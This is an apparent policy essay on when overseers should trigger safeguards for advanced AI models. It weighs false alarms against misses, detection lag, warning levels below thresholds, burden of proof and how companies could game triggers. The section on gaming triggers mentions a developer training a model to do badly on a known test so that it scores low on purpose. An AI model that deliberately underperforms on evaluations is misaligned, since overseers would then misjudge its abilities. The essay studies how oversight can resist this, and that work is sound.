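If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, only the last row justifies acting. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the probability needed to justify acting is 4.8%, which is below the base rate, so the overseer should have the safeguard in place before anyone runs a test and remove it only if a test raises no alarm.

The table also shows when waiting for more evidence makes sense. If the bar for acting is 4.8%, an overseer who has had one alarm would act whatever the second test found, because even a quiet result leaves a 4.9% chance, which is above the bar. Waiting would only add to the exposure. If the bar is 50%, the second test is worth waiting for because its result determines whether the overseer acts.

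The second test is much less useful if it shares data with the first. Suppose both use the same benchmark scores, and the second test gives a false alarm only when the first does too. The second test still gives 90 false alarms in 900 checks, but all 90 now coincide with a false alarm from the first, instead of 34. The chance of a real change after two alarms is then 64/154, or 42%, which is no longer high enough to justify acting if a false trigger and a missed change would be equally harmful. A breakpoint test and a cumulative-sum test on the same index would come close to this. Pretraining loss and an outside hacking test have less in common, though a change to the model or harness could still affect both.

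The base rate of real changes matters as much as the tests. If it is 2%, two independent alarms raise the chance of a real change to only 26%, but if it is 30%, they raise it to 88%. Nobody has enough history to set the base rate precisely, so an overseer should write down an estimate in advance and check whether a lower or higher one would change the decision.

### Matching the response to the evidence

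Each response has different downsides, so it makes little sense to use one trigger for all of them. The ratios below are invented, but they show how the same evidence can justify some responses and not others.

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Bar | When to take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for records and run more tests | 100 times | 1% | Always |
| Tighten security around the model | 20 times | 4.8% | By default, until a test is quiet |
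| Limit access to vetted customers | 6 times | 14% | After the first alarm |
| Stop training stronger models | Equal | 50% | After a second, independent alarm |

The first steps should be inexpensive and easy to undo. An overseer who restricts access to a model, for example, can widen it again the next month. Releasing a model's files for download should require much better evidence of safety than running a trial with vetted customers does, because nobody can recall the files once they are on thousands of computers.

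Anthropic already uses something like the third row. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company offers in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and hacking, while organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This makes a false alarm less harmful, because the people most likely to need the restricted abilities have a way to get them.

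A first-stage measure needs a deadline, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the overseer could limit access for 30 days while an outside tester runs the second test. The limit would continue if the developer delayed the test, but if the overseer caused the delay, the limit would lapse unless a senior official renewed it and explained why. OpenAI handled Astra in a similar way in August, imposing restrictions first and reaching a firmer judgement 25 days later, but the company set its own timetable.

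The trigger should also include the result that would end the measure. The evidence for ending the measure should be at least as good as the evidence for starting it, with the same model version and an equally demanding harness. It helps to set the probability threshold for lifting a restriction somewhat below the threshold for imposing it. Otherwise, a probability that moves between 13% and 15% could switch the restriction on and off every month.

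Experts agree on little about what should happen after a threshold is crossed. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in autumn 2024. Most thought companies should disclose a breach publicly and inform the main people affected, but they did not agree on what else companies should do. The survey's design may have suggested to participants that thresholds were desirable, and only 116 people finished it.

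### How late a warning can be

The cost rule assumes that test results arrive in time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how far a model may go past a threshold before anyone notices.

They put danger on a single scale. A test for an ability the model lacks always fails, and a test for one it has may or may not detect it. The overseer's estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, so it can be too low but never too high. If tests have a constant sensitivity r and the model is a distance d past the threshold, then

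chance of having missed the crossing = e^(−r × d)

Bova and colleagues' main example has a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and models that become one unit more dangerous each period. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The lags in the table are averages over detected crossings only.

| Testing above the threshold | Sensitivity | Crossing never detected | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
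| Equally good at every level | 2 | Almost never | 0.5 periods |
| Equally good at every level | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| Almost stops one unit above it | 2 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Almost stops one unit above it | 0.5 | 41% | 1.27 periods |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the testing is worse, because the crossings that were detected late are now missed and the average leaves out misses. An overseer who judged a testing programme by how quickly it had caught past crossings could therefore think it was improving when it was getting worse.

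The model also shows why it is risky to put all the hard tests just below a threshold. If an AI system moves past them in one release, there may be no harder test left to show that it has crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues also found that tests aimed only at the threshold give no warning that systems are approaching it. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones for later.

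Competition makes this difficult because companies want short, predictable testing periods. Even a good test may not help if people explain away its result. Bova and colleagues describe teams that dismiss an early warning as a false positive to meet a deadline, then run further tests designed to justify the dismissal. A simple defence is to decide beforehand which second test could overturn the first, and what result would be needed.

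These simulations could not establish the sensitivity of any real set of tests. They also assume that there are no false positives, which always makes more sensitive tests look better, so they can't determine how sensitive a trigger should be.

An overseer can reduce the lag by acting on estimates of what a model will be able to do by the time a review ends. At the late 2026 pace of Anthropic's index, the index would rise about 6 points during an eleven-week review. If no safeguard begins until a full review ends, the trigger should be set at least that far below the level it is meant to guard.

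### Warning levels below the threshold

Nobody can ethically test whether a model can take someone all the way to a working biological weapon, so testers measure parts of the process instead, such as planning or finding mistakes in a laboratory method. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can conclude that the model hasn't by pointing to one missing part.

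Requiring every test to succeed biases the result towards "not crossed" even if everyone is honest. Suppose there are five parts, the model can help with all of them, and each part's test has an 80% chance of showing it. If the tests are independent, all five will succeed only 33% of the time.

A 2026 proposal would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would concern a bottleneck that companies can measure, such as how long a task takes with a model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to safeguards for each level. Partial evidence would then be enough to require some precautions, and the company would have to justify omitting them.

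In Anthropic's November system card, for example, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work of teams using Claude Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mythos 5.2 would therefore have passed a 10-day warning level that Opus 5.5 had not, even though Anthropic judged both models to be below its upper threshold.

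More trigger levels bring more opportunities for false alarms, so the lower ones should require only modest measures. Evaluators may also test only what is easy to test. A model might save weeks of reading and planning while the difficult laboratory work remained as hard as before. Weapons experts would have to choose which bottlenecks to test, and they may be unable to publish their reasons.

### Acting before there is proof

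Precautionary activation predates the August restrictions on Astra. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, including stronger security against theft and filters aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out the need, as it had for earlier models. It described the step as provisional.

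OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In both cases the model went on sale with the safeguards in place. The companies avoided a long argument about where the line was, and their decision fits the cost rule if the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

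In November 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, its upper biological threshold, where a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic had teams use the model on two tasks, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, and in the second 14 of 16 did. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

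Mowshowitz agreed, and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model past the threshold. But he complained that Anthropic hadn't said what higher number would have. He also doubted that this kind of test would give advance notice when somebody found a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. Both criticisms seem right. Without a stated number, each improvement can seem too small to matter, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion at 5 out of 10.

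"Not crossed" is also an incomplete answer for an overseer. When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, it held that view "with some uncertainty" but gave no probability. If there was a 10% chance that the model had crossed CB-2, and a miss would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the matching safeguards would still be justified. A company could report both its best judgement and the chance that the judgement is wrong.

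Precaution is easiest when the safeguards are ready and the company can still sell the product. Acting on uncertain evidence is harder when crossing a threshold would require the company to stop training, and the 2025 cases provide little evidence of whether companies would do so.

Safeguards may also fail after they are activated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in one of its filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably. An overseer therefore has to test the safeguards as well as the model.

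Safeguards that work can still be too broad. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when it launched Fable 5 in June, that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. If one session in 100,000 were dangerous, a trigger rate of 4% would mean about 4,000 interruptions for every dangerous session. Each interruption caused limited disruption because an older model answered instead.

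By August, Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% while still blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This is a good way to relax a precaution because Anthropic removed restrictions where they were doing the least good and didn't have to declare the model safe.

### Who has to prove what

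The best argument for demanding proof first starts with how often alarms are wrong. In the worked example, four in five first alarms are false. Acting on a false alarm certainly harms identifiable people, such as biologists who lose a useful tool or security teams who can't search their own software for flaws. Testing also can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Showing that something happens less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a single occurrence, and a determined attacker might use the model in a way nobody tested. So an overseer allowed to act on any possibility could stop any model, including those of companies the government dislikes.

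The best argument for acting earlier is that the only proof may be the harm itself. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so a rule that requires proof from others gives it a reason to run few tests and publish little. Outside assessments can come late. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models came almost four months after the date it concerned, and by then a company may have used its last model to help train the next one.

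Other industries often put the burden of proving safety on the company. In US aviation, as Koessler and colleagues note, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Showing this by flying alone would take more than 300,000 years of fault-free flight, so manufacturers argue from the aircraft's design and from tests of its parts. AI developers can't yet do this nearly as well, because nobody understands how a model works in as much detail as engineers understand an aircraft.

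A company can also reach the right conclusion without supporting it well enough. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic did this in February. A strict rule would have required Anthropic to apply further safeguards until it produced a better argument. The rule would have caused a false alarm about the model, but it might have led to a better report.

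I would set the burden of proof by what each side wants to do. A developer that wants to release a model widely should have to show that it is probably below the threshold, because the developer has the evidence and makes the profit. A government that wants to stop research for months should have to show that crossing the threshold is likely. If a developer withholds the relevant tests, the government should have to prove less, but sharing secrets only with inspectors, in confidence, should not count as withholding.

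The standard of proof can decide whether a trigger is met. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is a doubling, and METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which Mowshowitz reported, is centred almost exactly on 2. There was therefore about an even chance that the pace had doubled. An overseer who requires only a 14% probability would treat the threshold as met, but one who requires the whole range to lie above 2 would not.

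### What false alarms do to later warnings

False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning, and the best evidence for this comes from tornado warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, which implies that forecasters consider a miss far worse than a false alarm.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They estimated that reducing false alarms and warning people earlier had about the same effect, so forecasters couldn't save lives simply by trading one for the other.

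The places they compared may have differed in ways they couldn't measure. In a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. People's beliefs about false alarms didn't match the real rates in their counties, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter, so alarm fatigue is plausible but not inevitable.

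The trigger rule can account for false alarms weakening later responses. Suppose a false alarm does harm F, a miss does 20F, and each false alarm makes the response to the next real jump 2% less effective. The expected loss is 2% of 20F, or 0.4F, which raises the total harm of a false alarm to 1.4F and the probability needed to trigger action from 4.8% to 6.5%. If the response becomes 10% less effective, that threshold rises to 13%. An overseer can limit this effect by starting with quiet steps, such as requesting records, and saving public warnings for confirmed results.

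The 2009 influenza pandemic shows why the choice of what to measure matters. On June 11, the World Health Organization declared the highest of its six pandemic phases because the new virus was spreading steadily in more than one region of the world. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how severe it was. Many national plans were tied to them, and in some countries the declaration activated contracts to buy vaccines.

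The illness was mild for most people, and much of the vaccine went unused. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people. Critics accused the organisation of exaggerating the danger. But the declaration met the organisation's own definition, and laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. A later study estimated that the true number in the first year was between about 150,000 and 575,000.

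In 2013 the World Health Organization separated its global pandemic phases from the measures that countries should take, and told governments to assess the risk to their own populations. AI policies can make the same separation. A model that passes a hacking test has shown an ability, but the right response also depends on who can use the model and how well defended the likely targets are. Passing the test could automatically require an assessment and minor precautions, while more burdensome precautions would depend on the expected harm.

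### How companies could game a trigger

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Koessler and colleagues warned that risk thresholds could encourage artificially low estimates, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues expected the same problem. They pointed out that a company may also underestimate risk unintentionally.

A company could avoid a trigger by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues calculated a ratio of 2.66 for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released the same model 60 days later, the ratio would have been 1.84, and a trigger set at 2 would not have applied. The model would have been just as capable during those 60 days, and Anthropic's researchers could have been using it.

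A company can also avoid a trigger by choosing which test to rely on. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic published both results, but a company could have relied on the first, even though the second is more relevant to a threshold about automated research.

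The trigger should specify the test before the model exists. But a developer can then train the model to do badly on that test or avoid teaching it the skills the test measures. An overseer could prepare several equally hard versions, keep them secret and choose one at random. Unannounced retests after release would make a deliberately low score harder to maintain. If the policy uses several tests, it must also specify whether one positive result is enough or all the tests must agree, since this choice can determine whether the trigger is met.

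The most direct method is to rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons. Mowshowitz found the new research wording acceptable but worried that the weapons threshold now considered only whether a model could replace scarce experts, leaving out other routes. He expects companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made good release decisions so far, but wanted companies to honour their commitments even when doing so seemed pointless.

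Thresholds need to change when they turn out to measure the wrong thing. A sensible compromise is to let a company revise a threshold at any time but apply the old wording to every model already in training. The company should also publish its recent models' results under both versions. If the result changes only for the model about to go on sale, the reason for the revision deserves scrutiny.

Competition can weaken triggers even if nobody cheats. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts a vague threshold, others will feel pressure to match it, and outsiders can't easily show that the vague threshold is weaker. They propose a common minimum, with a shared method of measurement, that companies could exceed but not undercut. But companies would then all be aiming at the same test, and a mistake in it would affect all of them at once, which is a reason to have a second test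 built by different people from different data.
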